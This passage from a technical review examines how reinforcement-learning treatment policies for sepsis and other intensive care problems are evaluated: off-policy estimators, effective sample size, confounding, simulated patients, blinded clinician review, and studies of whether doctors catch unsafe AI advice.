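Here π is the new policy's probability of the recorded action, π_c is the clinicians' probability, and the product runs over all decisions in the stay. If G is the outcome of a stay and n the number of stays, the two standard estimates are

importance sampling = Σ wG / n

weighted importance sampling = Σ wG / Σ w

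Importance sampling and weighted importance sampling give different estimates when the weights don't add up to the number of patients. If, by chance, 60 severe patients had received the low dose and 30 of them had died, importance sampling would give 190 deaths among 1,000 patients, or 19 per cent. Weighted importance sampling would divide the 190 by the total weight of 1,100 and give 17.3 per cent. The weighted estimate is slightly biased in small samples, but it is usually more stable and can't fall outside the range of recorded outcomes.

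Both methods need the clinicians' probabilities, which researchers have to estimate. Small errors in the estimates multiply over a stay. If the estimate is 10 per cent too high at each of 18 decisions, the weight is too small by a factor of 5.6 (1.1 to the power of 18).

*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) describes a *per-decision* version, which weights each reward using only the decisions made up to that point. This makes the estimate vary less when rewards arrive throughout a stay, such as rewards for an improving organ-failure score. It doesn't help when the only reward is for survival at the end, because the weight then includes every decision.

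#### How many stays the estimate rests on

A few heavily weighted stays can dominate the estimate. The *effective sample size* measures this:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size equals the number of stays with a weight above zero when those weights are equal, and it is close to 1 when one stay has nearly all the weight. In the table above it is 1,000² / (720 × 1.11² + 40 × 5²), or about 529, although 760 patients matched.

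Researchers can resample patients to get a margin of error. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), for example, used weighted importance sampling on 6,928 held-out MIMIC-IV patients and resampled them 10,000 times. But resampling can't make up for a small effective sample, because it can't draw a rare and highly informative stay that isn't in the data.

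### Why agreement makes the estimate more reliable

Suppose a policy always recommends the same action in a given state, each stay involves 18 decisions, and clinicians take the recommended action half the time. A single disagreement gives a stay a weight of zero, so only stays that match at all 18 decisions count, which is one in 262,144. If clinicians take the recommended action 90 per cent of the time, 15 per cent of stays match throughout, so 10,000 stays yield about 1,500 usable ones.

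The table extends this to other levels of agreement, assuming that decisions are independent. The last column gives the number of deaths in the remaining stays, the only ones the policy would have changed. This number is based on the AI Clinician's mortality of 18.9 per cent, assumed to be the same in matched and unmatched stays.

| Agreement per decision | Usable stays in 10,000 | Most deaths the policy could prevent |
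|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 | 1,890 |
| 80% | 180 | 1,856 |
| 90% | 1,501 | 1,606 |
| 95% | 3,972 | 1,139 |
| 99% | 8,345 | 313 |

High agreement therefore makes the estimate more reliable but leaves less room to improve on current care. A perfect copy of the clinician policy gives every stay a weight of one. Researchers can then estimate its value very precisely, but the result is just the value of current care.

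High average agreement with clinicians isn't enough for a reliable estimate if the disagreements are mostly over the sickest patients. This is how never treating patients appeared better than the doctors' care in most of the AI Clinician's models. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives a similar example, which is partly why it does not use statistical off-policy evaluation.

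### Designing policies that records can test

Matsson and colleagues design their policies around this trade-off. The policies choose among the *k* actions that clinicians take most often in each group of similar patients. When *k* is above 1, the policy chooses among those actions in the same relative proportions as clinicians do. Raising *k* brings the policy closer to current practice and increases the effective sample size.

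They tested the policies on 11,482 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with at most 24 hours of four-hour blocks per patient. Survival scored +100 and death −100. These are averages over 50 random divisions of the data:

| Policy | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common action | 74.1 | 64 |
| Two most common actions | 74.6 | 278 |
| Three most common actions | 75.1 | 629 |
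| Best average outcome among the three most common | 85.3 | 7 |
| Four reinforcement learning policies | 67.3 to 89.3 | 2 to 19 |
| Random choice | 97.9 | 2 |

The value of 97.9 in the last row would mean that 99 per cent of patients survive if a computer chooses their doses at random. With an effective sample size of 2, the estimate is little more than the outcome of one or two patients. Most patients in the data survived, so it usually comes out close to +100. The high values for reinforcement learning in the rows above call for similar caution because they are based on nearly as little evidence.

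The policy that uses the three most common actions has far better support. Its value corresponds to survival of 87.6 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent under clinicians. But with 629 effective stays, a rough 95 per cent margin on its survival rate is 2.6 points either way, which is larger than the 1.8-point gain. Matsson and colleagues report the range containing the middle half of their 50 results, which is narrower than a 95 per cent margin.

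The gain could also appear without any improvement in treatment, because these policies differ from clinicians mainly by leaving out unusual doses. As with the cloned policies discussed earlier, this may remove some of the sickest patients from the estimate. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that hidden factors could bias their results, especially for the policies that also use outcomes.

Their results in rheumatoid arthritis have better statistical support. Treatment decisions there are months apart, and patients often stay on the same drug. The policy of choosing the most common treatment had an effective sample size of 406 out of 779. Estimated disease activity under this policy was 1.8 points lower than under current practice, on an index where 10 separates low from moderate activity.

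When Pei and colleagues tested their language-model policy for sepsis at a Beijing hospital, they mixed its probabilities with the clinicians' until the effective sample size at every step was at least 10 per cent of the validation patients and no patient had more than 10 per cent of the weight. The estimated gain was 0.058 on a scale from −1 to +1, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.043 to 0.172. On MIMIC-III, without the mixing, it had been 0.214. The two hospitals differ in other ways, but some of the fall is to be expected because the mixture changes less of what clinicians do. The Beijing estimate is also for the mixture, so it doesn't show how the original policy would have performed.

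### Predicting outcomes instead of weighting them

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) uses a model to predict the outcome of taking each action and then following the new policy. It needs no weights, so it can use every stay.

1. Start with a model Q(s, a) that gives every action in every state a value of zero.
2. For each recorded decision, calculate a target: the reward that followed, plus 0.99 times the model's value for what the *new policy* would do in the next state.
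3. Refit the model to these targets, and repeat until the values settle.
4. Average the values of the policy's choices at the start of each stay.

The recorded action determines the next state, but the value from that state on depends on the action the policy would choose there. If clinicians rarely chose that action, the model has to extrapolate its value from other cases. That estimate becomes part of the target for the previous decision, so errors carry back to earlier decisions in the stay.

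FQE is still better than using the values a policy learned in training. Training picks whichever action has the highest value, so it favours actions whose values are too high by chance. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), a study of drugs to prevent clots after a stroke, measured this error across about 450 training runs on Korean patients. The gains calculated from training values were 5 to 131 times larger than those from FQE.

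#### Correcting the model with recorded outcomes

A *doubly robust* estimate starts from the model's prediction and corrects it with weighted outcomes. For a single decision it is

average of [V(s) + w × (G − Q(s, a))]

where V(s) is the predicted value of following the policy from state s. Suppose a model of the no-effect drug predicts that 40 per cent of severe patients die on the low dose, when the true figure is 50. It predicts 40 deaths among mild patients and 80 among severe ones, or 120 in total. Among the 40 severe patients who received the low dose, it expected 16 deaths but there were 20. Each of the four extra deaths has a weight of 5, which adds 20 and brings the total to the correct 140.

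If the model is right but the weights are wrong, the differences between outcomes and predictions average out to zero, and the estimate is still correct. The method fails when both are wrong. The weights also become unstable in long stays, which makes the estimate unstable.

### Two estimates that agree on an unlikely result

Pei and colleagues evaluated their policy on 500 held-out MIMIC-III patients with a doubly robust estimate and FQE. Both favoured it over the clinicians.

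| | Doubly robust | FQE | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| Language-model policy | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |
| Random choice | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |

Survival scored +1 and death −1, discounted by 1 per cent per decision. The average stay had 9.6 decisions, so the value would be about 0.92 if every patient survived. By the same conversion, a value of 0.881 means that about 2 per cent of patients would die under the policy, whereas 15.2 per cent actually died. Better doses of fluid and vasopressor are very unlikely to prevent more than four in five deaths from sepsis.

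Such a figure can arise because the effective sample size was only two patients. One patient had two-thirds of the total weight. Pei and colleagues also limited each ratio of probabilities to between 1/20 and 20, which changed 47 per cent of the ratios. The estimate was almost the same without the limit (0.877), but that doesn't make up for the small effective sample.

The FQE estimate of about 13 per cent mortality under the policy is more plausible. But the same method puts mortality under the clinicians at about 19 per cent, roughly four points above the observed rate. With an error that large, FQE provides only weak evidence for the policy's apparent gain of about six points.

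Pei and colleagues treat agreement between the two methods as more informative than either alone, because the methods fail in different ways. The principle is sound, but the methods aren't independent here, since the doubly robust estimate starts from the FQE predictions. Their estimates for the random policy have opposite signs, and one of them, −1.498, is worse than the worst possible outcome.

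Even a conventional network trained to imitate clinicians had an effective sample size of only 2.46, because small differences between its policy and the estimated clinician policy multiplied over the stay. Pei and colleagues had also sharpened the network's probabilities towards the most common actions, which probably added to the differences. They say that their values are not proven treatment effects and that prospective evaluation is needed before clinical use.

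### Running the policy on simulated patients

A researcher can also train a model to predict how patients change after each treatment, then let the policy treat simulated patients. *DT²* (2026) points out that people can inspect the simulated courses and discard any that break known constraints. But if the discarded courses mostly ended in death, removing them would make the policy look safer.

Pickard, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *EHR-MPC*, compared simulation with weighting. They trained a transformer on the records of 36,930 ICU patients from eight hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The model generates a patient's future events one by one. A planner tries several treatments in the model and chooses the one with the best simulated result. Pickard and colleagues compared this planner with a conventional reinforcement learning policy in three ways:

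- Per-decision weighted importance sampling gave both policies a higher value than the clinicians, with little to separate them.
- In simulation, the planner clearly beat the reinforcement learning policy.
- To check whether the planner was exploiting errors in its own simulator, they let it plan with a version saved 40 per cent of the way through training and scored it with a later version. It still outperformed the clinicians, by a slightly smaller margin.

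The last result rules out less than Pickard and colleagues say. They write that it rules out mere exploitation of a shared model, but both versions learned from the same records with the same design, so they can make the same errors about treatment.

In another test, the researchers added increasing numbers of doses of a drug to the simulated records of severely ill patients. With corticosteroids, predicted mortality fell from 38 per cent with one dose to 12 per cent with twenty. With vasopressors, it rose from 49 per cent with one dose to 73 per cent with ten, then fell to 52 per cent with twenty. Doctors give more vasopressor to patients who are dying, so the rise may reflect how ill the recipients are rather than the drug's effect. A planner that relies on these predictions will favour corticosteroids and avoid vasopressors, and a simulator that makes the same predictions will score it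 well for doing so.

Pickard and colleagues acknowledge that such confounding can make the simulated courses unreliable. They regard consistency between weighting and simulation as stronger evidence than either alone, which is correct, but unmeasured confounding can bias both estimates in the same direction.

### How the reward and the search can create a gain

An estimate also depends on what counts as a good outcome. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, tested this with policies for setting ventilators in COVID-19 patients, using data from 1,118 Dutch ICU admissions. Their reward combined short-term gas exchange with final outcomes such as death and length of stay. They trained policies under six weightings of the two parts and evaluated each under the other five. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 looked good at first, but 44 per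 cent of those did poorly when the weighting changed.

This is a useful filter, but every round uses the same patient data and the same estimate of the clinician policy, so an error in either can survive all the rounds. When researchers pick the policy with the highest of thousands of noisy estimates, they also tend to pick one whose estimate is too high by luck. They need a fresh set of patients to estimate the value of the chosen policy.

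*Position* (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. Results varied considerably with the evaluation measure and the problem setup, and under some combinations random policies scored better than the learned ones.

Rhee found that the choice of reward could determine whether a learned policy appeared better than physicians. The main analysis covered 44,894 stroke patients and used a reward based on disability three months later. With an added penalty for early deterioration, FQE estimated a gain of 0.0101 for the learned policy over physicians (p = 0.0002). Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from their condition before treatment, and subtracted its predictions from the rewards. This reduced the gain to 0.0025, which could easily be due to chance. When the reward was based on disability after one year, the same adjustment reduced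 the gain from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

Rhee concludes that the original reward mostly reflected how ill patients were at the start. The drop is a good reason to distrust the first result, but baseline illness may not fully explain it. Two policies that treat the same patients start from the same baseline, so subtracting a prediction based on that baseline can't change the true difference between them. If the estimated difference changes, either FQE failed to adjust properly for baseline illness or the comparison has changed. Both may have happened here. Training with the new reward seems to have produced a different policy, and the new reward also left out a separate penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery.

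### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Weighting, FQE and doubly robust estimates all fail if the record omits a cause of both treatment and outcome. In the earlier variant of the no-effect example, the 200 severe patients were two groups of 100, with a 30 and a 70 per cent risk of death. Doctors could tell the groups apart and gave the low dose to 35 patients in the first and five in the second. Of these 40 patients, 14 would die. Each has a weight of 5, so the 14 deaths count as 70. Adding the 40 deaths among mild patients gives 110, or 11 per cent, when the true figure is still 14 per cent. A model trained on the same record would learn the same wrong death rate, so a doubly robust estimate would be wrong too.

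A *sensitivity model* asks how strong the hidden factor would have to be to overturn the result. It assumes that the factor can change the odds of clinicians choosing the recommended action by at most a factor Γ. If the recorded probability is p, the correct weight for a single decision then lies between

1 + (1 − p) / (Γp) and 1 + Γ(1 − p) / p

With Γ = 1.5, the weight of 5 for severe patients could be from 3.7 to 7, and the weight of 1.11 for mild patients from 1.07 to 1.17. In the worst case, the patients who died have the largest weights, which gives 14 × 7 + 36 × 1.17 = 140 deaths. In the best case they have the smallest, which gives 90. Mortality under the policy is therefore between 9 and 14 per cent.

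Clinicians' mortality was 14 per cent, so a hidden factor of 1.5 is enough to erase the apparent gain. That is small compared with the factor in the example, where doctors gave the low dose to 5 per cent of the frailest patients but to 20 per cent of all severe patients, a 4.75-fold difference in the odds.

Longer stays make the problem much worse. If a hidden factor can change the odds by 1.5 at each of 18 decisions, the weight of a stay can be wrong by a factor of up to about 1,500. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) builds this worst-case reasoning into a step-by-step method related to FQE. Its case study uses MIMIC-III sepsis data because the doctors treating those patients probably relied on information that the database lacks.

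The *E-value* is a simpler summary for a single comparison. It is the strength of association a hidden factor would need with both treatment and outcome to explain the result away. For a risk ratio RR, it equals RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), so a risk ratio of 1.27 gives an E-value of 1.86. Rhee's gain of 0.0101 is only 6 per cent of one point on the seven-level disability scale, but its E-value was 18.37, which seems to make it almost impossible for a hidden factor to explain away. Rhee had obtained the risk ratio with an unusual conversion based on the gain divided by its standard error, which gives even a tiny effect a huge E-value if the study is large enough. Rhee concludes that the E-value can't detect a problem with the reward.

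Researchers can test for hidden factors with a *negative control*, an outcome the policy can't have affected, such as a fracture in the year before admission. They leave this outcome out of the patient's state and run the whole evaluation on it. If the policy appears to have prevented fractures that had already happened, the weighting has favoured healthier patients. If the policy appears to have had no effect, that is reassuring only about hidden factors related to the control.

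### Writing down the trial the estimate stands in for

Many flaws become obvious when researchers describe the randomised trial they would have run and then imitate it with the records. This is called *target-trial emulation*. A protocol for a sepsis policy might look like this:

| Part of the protocol | Example |
|---|---|
| Who enters | Adults in intensive care with suspected infection and a mean arterial pressure below 65 after one litre of fluid |
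| When follow-up starts | The first moment a patient meets those criteria |
| What is compared | The policy's doses, updated every four hours for 72 hours, against usual care |
| Permitted departures | Doctors may refuse a dose for listed reasons, such as a move to comfort care |
| Outcome | Death from any cause within 90 days of the start |
| Analysis | Weighted and doubly robust estimates, with the adjustment factors chosen in advance |

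The AI Clinician's data would not fit such a protocol. The data for each stay begin 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis, when nobody could have enrolled the patient. They also exclude patients from whom doctors later withdrew treatment, but a trial can't exclude people because of something that happens after they enter.

The protocol also specifies the comparison. *Evaluation of clinical utility in emulated clinical trials* (2025) defines the benefit of a treatment rule as the average outcome if everyone followed it, minus the average outcome under standard care. Hospitals need to know this difference, and comparing matched with unmatched patients, or the policy with no treatment, doesn't measure it. Hidden factors can still bias the estimate in an emulated trial, because nobody assigned the treatments at random.

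### Tests against a known answer

Researchers can check an estimator properly only when they know the policy's true value, so they usually build an artificial problem. The same 2025 paper on clinical utility tested two weighting and two modelling estimators on simulated patients, including a setting in which the rule brought no benefit and any estimated benefit was therefore an error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tested seven estimators on sequences of 4 to 64 decisions in a simplified home-visiting programme. It calculated the policy's true value exactly, repeated the test 500 times, and also gave the estimators deliberately faulty component models. In both papers the simulated record contains everything that influenced treatment, which makes the estimators' task easier than it would be with real hospital data.

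Such tests have had mixed results. Rhee cites a 2021 comparison by Tang and Wiens in which FQE ranked policies well, with a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with less than 0.3 for values from training. But a good ranking doesn't guarantee that the best policy beats the clinicians. Estimates can also be far too optimistic, as were those from blocked data in the diabetes simulator described earlier.

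*APRIL* (2025) tries to use real patients to test value estimates against a known answer. It splits MIMIC-IV into two groups, learns a policy from each by behaviour cloning, and uses one group's records to estimate the value of the other group's policy. It treats the average reward that the other group actually received as the true value. The paper reports that the cloned policies matched held-out decisions about 90 per cent of the time or more. But the two groups are clinically different by design. If one group is sicker, its average reward reflects its patients as well as its treatment, so a perfect estimator could appear wrong.

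### What to demand before believing an estimate

- **The effective sample size**, as a number and as a share of the test stays. Rhee suggests at least 10 per cent before relying on weights. The largest share held by any one patient should accompany it.
- **The clinicians' own value from the same estimator**, next to their actual outcomes. The error there should be much smaller than the claimed gain.
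- **The gain in deaths per 100 patients.** A policy that appears to prevent most deaths has probably exposed a fault in the method.
- **Results for useless policies**, including random doses, no treatment and a copy of the clinicians. If random doses do well, nothing else in the table is reliable.
- **At least two estimators that don't share a model**, with an explanation of any disagreement.
- **The share of ratios that the researchers limited or clipped**, and the result without the limit.
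- **A list of the states where clinicians rarely chose the recommended action**, with the number of patients in each. Doctors can then judge whether those are the patients who matter most.
- **The number of policies and rewards the researchers tried**, with a final estimate on patients who played no part in the choice.
- **The size of hidden factor that would erase the gain**, and the result of at least one negative control.
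- **A trial protocol** that states who enters, when follow-up starts and what usual care means.

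## Review and simulated use by clinicians

Clinicians who read a patient's case can judge whether a particular recommendation is sensible. An off-policy estimate can't show this because it is an average over many patients, and an action-matching score compares each recommendation only with the one dose that the treating team gave. Clinicians may accept several treatments for the same patient, and they may reject the one in the record. Researchers can also show doctors the policy's advice while they prescribe, to find out whether the doctors catch its mistakes.

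### One patient, several acceptable treatments

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, five intensive care specialists rated every treatment option for six complex sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). Each patient had 14 to 16 options, which combined fluids or diuretics with vasopressors. For each patient, one to four options received the highest rating, and the panel thought at least three would probably help. A policy scored on agreement with the treating doctor could therefore choose a top-rated treatment and get no credit because the doctor chose a different one.

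Another 228 American critical care physicians then chose treatments for these patients. Without computer advice, they chose, as a group, an average of 7.7 different options per patient and picked a top-rated one in 47.1 per cent of decisions. In cases this hard, agreement with one doctor's choice is weak evidence that a treatment is good.

Sometimes a learned policy and most reviewing clinicians agree on an action that differs from the recorded one. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, showed 24 ICU clinicians four MIMIC-IV patients with the AI Clinician's advice. One was a 63-year-old woman with low blood pressure, whose doctors had raised her vasopressor and left her fluids unchanged. The AI Clinician recommended more fluid and no change in vasopressor. Most of the senior physicians who assessed her without seeing that advice chose the same treatment,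 yet an action-matching score would count the recommendation as an error. On average, fewer than four senior physicians per case gave an unaided opinion, so their majority isn't a firm standard either.

Clinicians can also disagree with advice that follows guidelines. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed a language model's advice on breathing support in 20 cases. They found 95 per cent of it consistent with the guidelines, but agreed with it in only 65 per cent of cases.

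### Hiding which choice came from the computer

Reviewers who know that a dose came from a computer may judge it more harshly, or more leniently, than a colleague's. A blinded comparison avoids this by showing each reviewer the patient's data up to the moment of the decision, then three treatments in random order: the treating doctor's, the policy's and a decoy. The decoy is a dose that most doctors should refuse, perhaps taken from the list of hazards that clinicians drew up for earlier tests. If the doctor's dose and the policy's are the same, reviewers see it once, along with two decoys.

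Small details can reveal whether a treatment was chosen by a clinician or a learned policy. A norepinephrine dose of 0.137 looks computed, so researchers should round all doses in the same way. They should also hide what happened to the patient afterwards. For each treatment, reviewers should say whether they would choose it, whether they would accept it from a colleague, and whether they would step in to stop it. They should then guess whether it came from a clinician or the policy. If their guesses are no better than chance, the blinding has probably worked.

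Suppose reviewers judge 200 decisions, and the policy matched the recorded action in 160 of them.

| | Both acceptable | Only the policy's | Only the recorded | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy matched the record (160) | 152 | – | – | 8 |
| Policy differed (40) | 22 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

The policy's choice matches the recorded choice in 160 of 200 decisions, an action-matching score of 80 per cent, but reviewers accept the policy's choice in 180 (90 per cent). These 180 are 152 of the matches and 28 of the 40 mismatches. Reviewers accept the recorded choice in 183 decisions (91.5 per cent). Each match needs two decoys and each mismatch needs one, which makes 360 decoys. If reviewers also accepted 216 of the decoys (60 per cent), the 90 per cent acceptance rate would mean little, because they would be accepting most of the options they saw.

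Clinicians can approve most of a model's recommendations even when some are dangerous, so reviewers also need to be asked about stopping a treatment. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, seven critical care clinicians reviewed drug regimens from four language models, now several generations old. The clinicians would have continued 55 to 67 per cent of the drugs, depending on the model, but 16 to 57 per cent of the regimens contained a life-threatening recommendation.

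Several studies use parts of this design. *AI-Generated Treatment Recommendations in Newly Diagnosed Lung Cancer* hid each real decision among five randomly ordered recommendations, and a second reviewer rescored all 135 recommendations. The reviewers knew that exactly one of the five was real, which may have tempted them to look for it. In intensive care, *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025) is a protocol for a "Clinician Turing Test" of a ventilator assistant called AVA. A MedPath registry entry, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-Based Clinical Decision Support for Sepsis and ARDS*, gives a target of 350 clinicians, who will rate the safety and appropriateness of treatment plans and guess whether each came from a clinician or the software. The ratings will be more useful than the guesses, because a policy that copied doctors' mistakes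 would be hard to tell from a doctor, and one that chose better doses might be easy to spot.

The sepsis panel went further by rating every option without seeing the software's output. Researchers can reuse those ratings to score any later policy on the same patients. But rating every option works only when the list is short, and it takes effort. The panel had to discuss 28 of the 88 options because individual ratings differed by more than three points.

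### Preferred and acceptable doses in a 2020 pilot

When a policy recommends exact doses, reviewers can give a range of doses instead of rating a list of options. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal, 2020) tested this approach with three intensive care consultants from one London hospital group, using the records of ten patients from MIMIC-III. The paper calls this "shadow mode", a term that usually means running a system on live patients without letting it affect their care, but these consultants saw only old records. They entered a dose of each drug and how uncertain they were about it, and the study represented each answer as a bell curve.

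Li and colleagues calculated two scores from the curves. The *P-score* measures how strongly the consultants preferred an action, and the *C-score* is the share of consultants who would find it acceptable. Suppose three consultants would accept 200–400, 100–300 and 250–600 ml of fluid. A policy's dose of 275 ml would have a C-score of 1, and a recorded dose of 500 ml would have a C-score of 0.33.

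| | Recorded action | AI Clinician | Li and colleagues' policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids: P-score | 0.454 | 0.434 | 0.448 |
| Fluids: C-score | 0.578 | 0.622 | 0.644 |
| Fluids: acceptable to no consultant | 13.3% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Vasopressors: P-score | 0.584 | 0.286 | 0.488 |
| Vasopressors: C-score | 0.700 | 0.467 | 0.644 |
| Vasopressors: acceptable to no consultant | 3.3% | 23.3% | 3.3% |

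The consultants found the recorded fluid dose acceptable only 58 per cent of the time, less often than they accepted either policy's dose. In 13 per cent of decisions, none of them would have accepted the recorded dose. This doesn't prove the treating doctors wrong because, as Li and colleagues point out, the result may reflect events that the data don't show.

The figures are consistent with 30 decisions and 90 individual judgements. If so, the consultants accepted 52 of the recorded fluid doses and 58 of the new policy's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They accepted clearly fewer of the AI Clinician's vasopressor doses than of the recorded ones (42 against 63). But this result comes from only ten patients, and Li and colleagues call the exercise a small pilot.

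The researchers count a dose as "acceptable" if the consultant's bell curve has a height of at least 0.01 at that dose, but the height depends on the units. If a consultant preferred 200 ml, with a standard deviation of 50 ml, the curve would peak at 0.008, and even the preferred dose would count as unacceptable unless the researchers had rescaled the doses first. Asking consultants for the lowest and highest acceptable dose would be simpler.

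### How far advice moves a prescription

Reviewers in a blinded comparison judge advice that nobody will use, whereas the screen-based experiment by Nagendran and colleagues tested what happens when doctors see advice before prescribing. It used 24 patients from MIMIC-III, and each of the 86 doctors prescribed for 16 of them, the first four as practice. For some patients, the doctors saw only the clinical data. For others, they also saw either the doses other doctors had given in similar cases or the AI Clinician's doses with or without an explanation. The explanation listed the five measurements that most influenced which state the patient was assigned to.

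| Added information | Average shift in fluid (ml/hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (micrograms/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI doses | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI doses with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts were statistically significant with AI advice but not with other doctors' doses. The averages don't account for the direction of the shifts and compare different doctors treating the same patient, so they probably include some ordinary variation between doctors.

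Explaining the advice made no substantial difference. Doctors who said they found explanations useful did not follow the explained advice more closely, so a survey of users is a poor guide to how much a policy influences them. The experiment had no correct answers, so it can't show whether the changes in doctors' decisions would have helped patients.

### Unsafe advice in a mock intensive care unit

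In a mock ICU, Festor and colleagues tested whether physicians catch bad advice. They invented all the recommendations so that they would know which were unsafe. Each of the 38 physicians saw four safe and two unsafe recommendations, giving 152 safe and 76 unsafe trials. The unsafe ones were extreme doses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. The physicians were told that the tool had done well on past records but that nobody had tested it prospectively.

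The physicians prescribed first, then saw the advice and prescribed again. They also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92 per cent for unsafe advice, but that figure includes physicians who only asked for a senior or second opinion. They would have let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, and in about six of those cases the physician didn't ask for help either.

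The downside of refusing safe advice depends on how common unsafe advice is. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe, at these rates 17 unsafe recommendations in every 10,000 would get through and 2,871 safe ones would be blocked.

Festor and colleagues also looked at what influenced the physicians:

- Unsafe advice made them more cautious. Requests for a second opinion rose from 40 per cent before any advice to 57 per cent after unsafe advice.
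- Junior physicians asked for a second opinion far more often than senior ones (70 against 28 per cent). They stopped unsafe advice slightly less often, but the difference was not significant.
- A researcher playing the bedside nurse tried three times to change each physician's mind about one unsafe recommendation. Two of the 38, both junior, switched from stopping it to accepting it.
- Vasopressor prescriptions moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The physicians who moved most tended to ask for a second opinion.

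*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of these physicians looked. Their gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones. The extra attention went almost entirely to the recommendation. The physicians did not pay significantly more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

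The stopping rate may be lower on a busy ward, because the physicians in the study had no time pressure and a researcher asked them whether they would stop each dose. A third of the advice was unsafe, and the unsafe doses were extreme. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of doses may have made the stopping rate too high.

### The safety of doctor and policy together

A policy's error rate can't show how safe it is in use, because doctors catch some errors, accept others and change much of the advice. The clearest measurement of these responses comes from the 228 physicians who treated the six complex patients. They saw advice in one of three formats for most cases and no advice for one case.

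| Decisions made by | Top-rated treatment chosen |
|---|---|
| Always following the single recommendation | 31.8% |
| Physicians without advice | 47.1% |
| Physicians shown a single recommendation | 56.3% |
| Physicians shown two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| Physicians shown one to three options to avoid | 42.9% |

In the records of 6,928 other patients, the policy had matched clinicians on 67.6 per cent of fluid decisions and 90.5 per cent of vasopressor decisions, and weighted importance sampling gave it a higher value than theirs. But the overall match did not show that the policy's estimated advantage was significantly smaller, and possibly negative, in patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and in those for whom it found widely differing options. These were the cases where doctors most wanted help.

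The way the software chooses treatments may explain some of its bad advice. It finds 100 similar patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. On one screen, it recommends stopping fluids and weaning the patient off all vasopressors. Doctors do this when patients are recovering, so the death rate may be low because those patients were already getting better.

Physicians shown a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. Their lead over unaided physicians was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the advice helped. Part of their success came from changing the advice. They chose the exact recommendation in 26.8 per cent of decisions, compared with 8.0 per cent for physicians who hadn't seen it. This increase was similar for good and poor advice, but when the advice was poor, they seemed more likely to choose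 a treatment one step away from it, and those neighbouring treatments were often top-rated. The researchers suggest that a recommendation physicians disagreed with made them reconsider the case. This is a conjecture, supported by comments from seven participants and an analysis added after data collection.

Sivaraman and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in their 24 clinicians. Seven ignored the AI Clinician, while twelve "negotiated", for example by accepting its fluid advice and delaying the vasopressor. Accepting only part of a recommendation could be dangerous if the parts depend on each other. A policy may recommend little fluid because it also recommends a vasopressor, and a doctor who accepts only the fluid advice then gives a treatment that neither the doctor nor the policy would have chosen alone. The study measured partial acceptance, but not whether it causes harm. Off-policy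 estimates don't cover these mixed treatments, because they are calculated as if patients received what the policy recommends.

Whether supervision is enough depends on how many of the doctors' errors the policy corrects and how many new ones it adds. Suppose doctors alone make 20 unsafe choices in 1,000 decisions, and a policy recommends 30 unsafe choices in other decisions. If good advice corrects eight of the doctors' errors and doctors stop 83 per cent of the policy's, about 17 unsafe choices remain, slightly fewer than the 20 without the policy. If doctors stop only 60 per cent, 24 remain, and using the same policy makes care less safe.

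### When the policy nearly always agrees

Researchers have measured how wrong advice affects clinicians in other fields. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Training in AI may not prevent such errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and those given deliberately flawed advice from a language model still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

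Doctors in the mock ICU resisted bad advice much better than those reading mammograms. This may be because extreme doses are easier to recognise than a plausible but wrong reading of a mammogram, or because the ICU doctors had committed to their own dose before they saw the advice, but nobody has separated these explanations.

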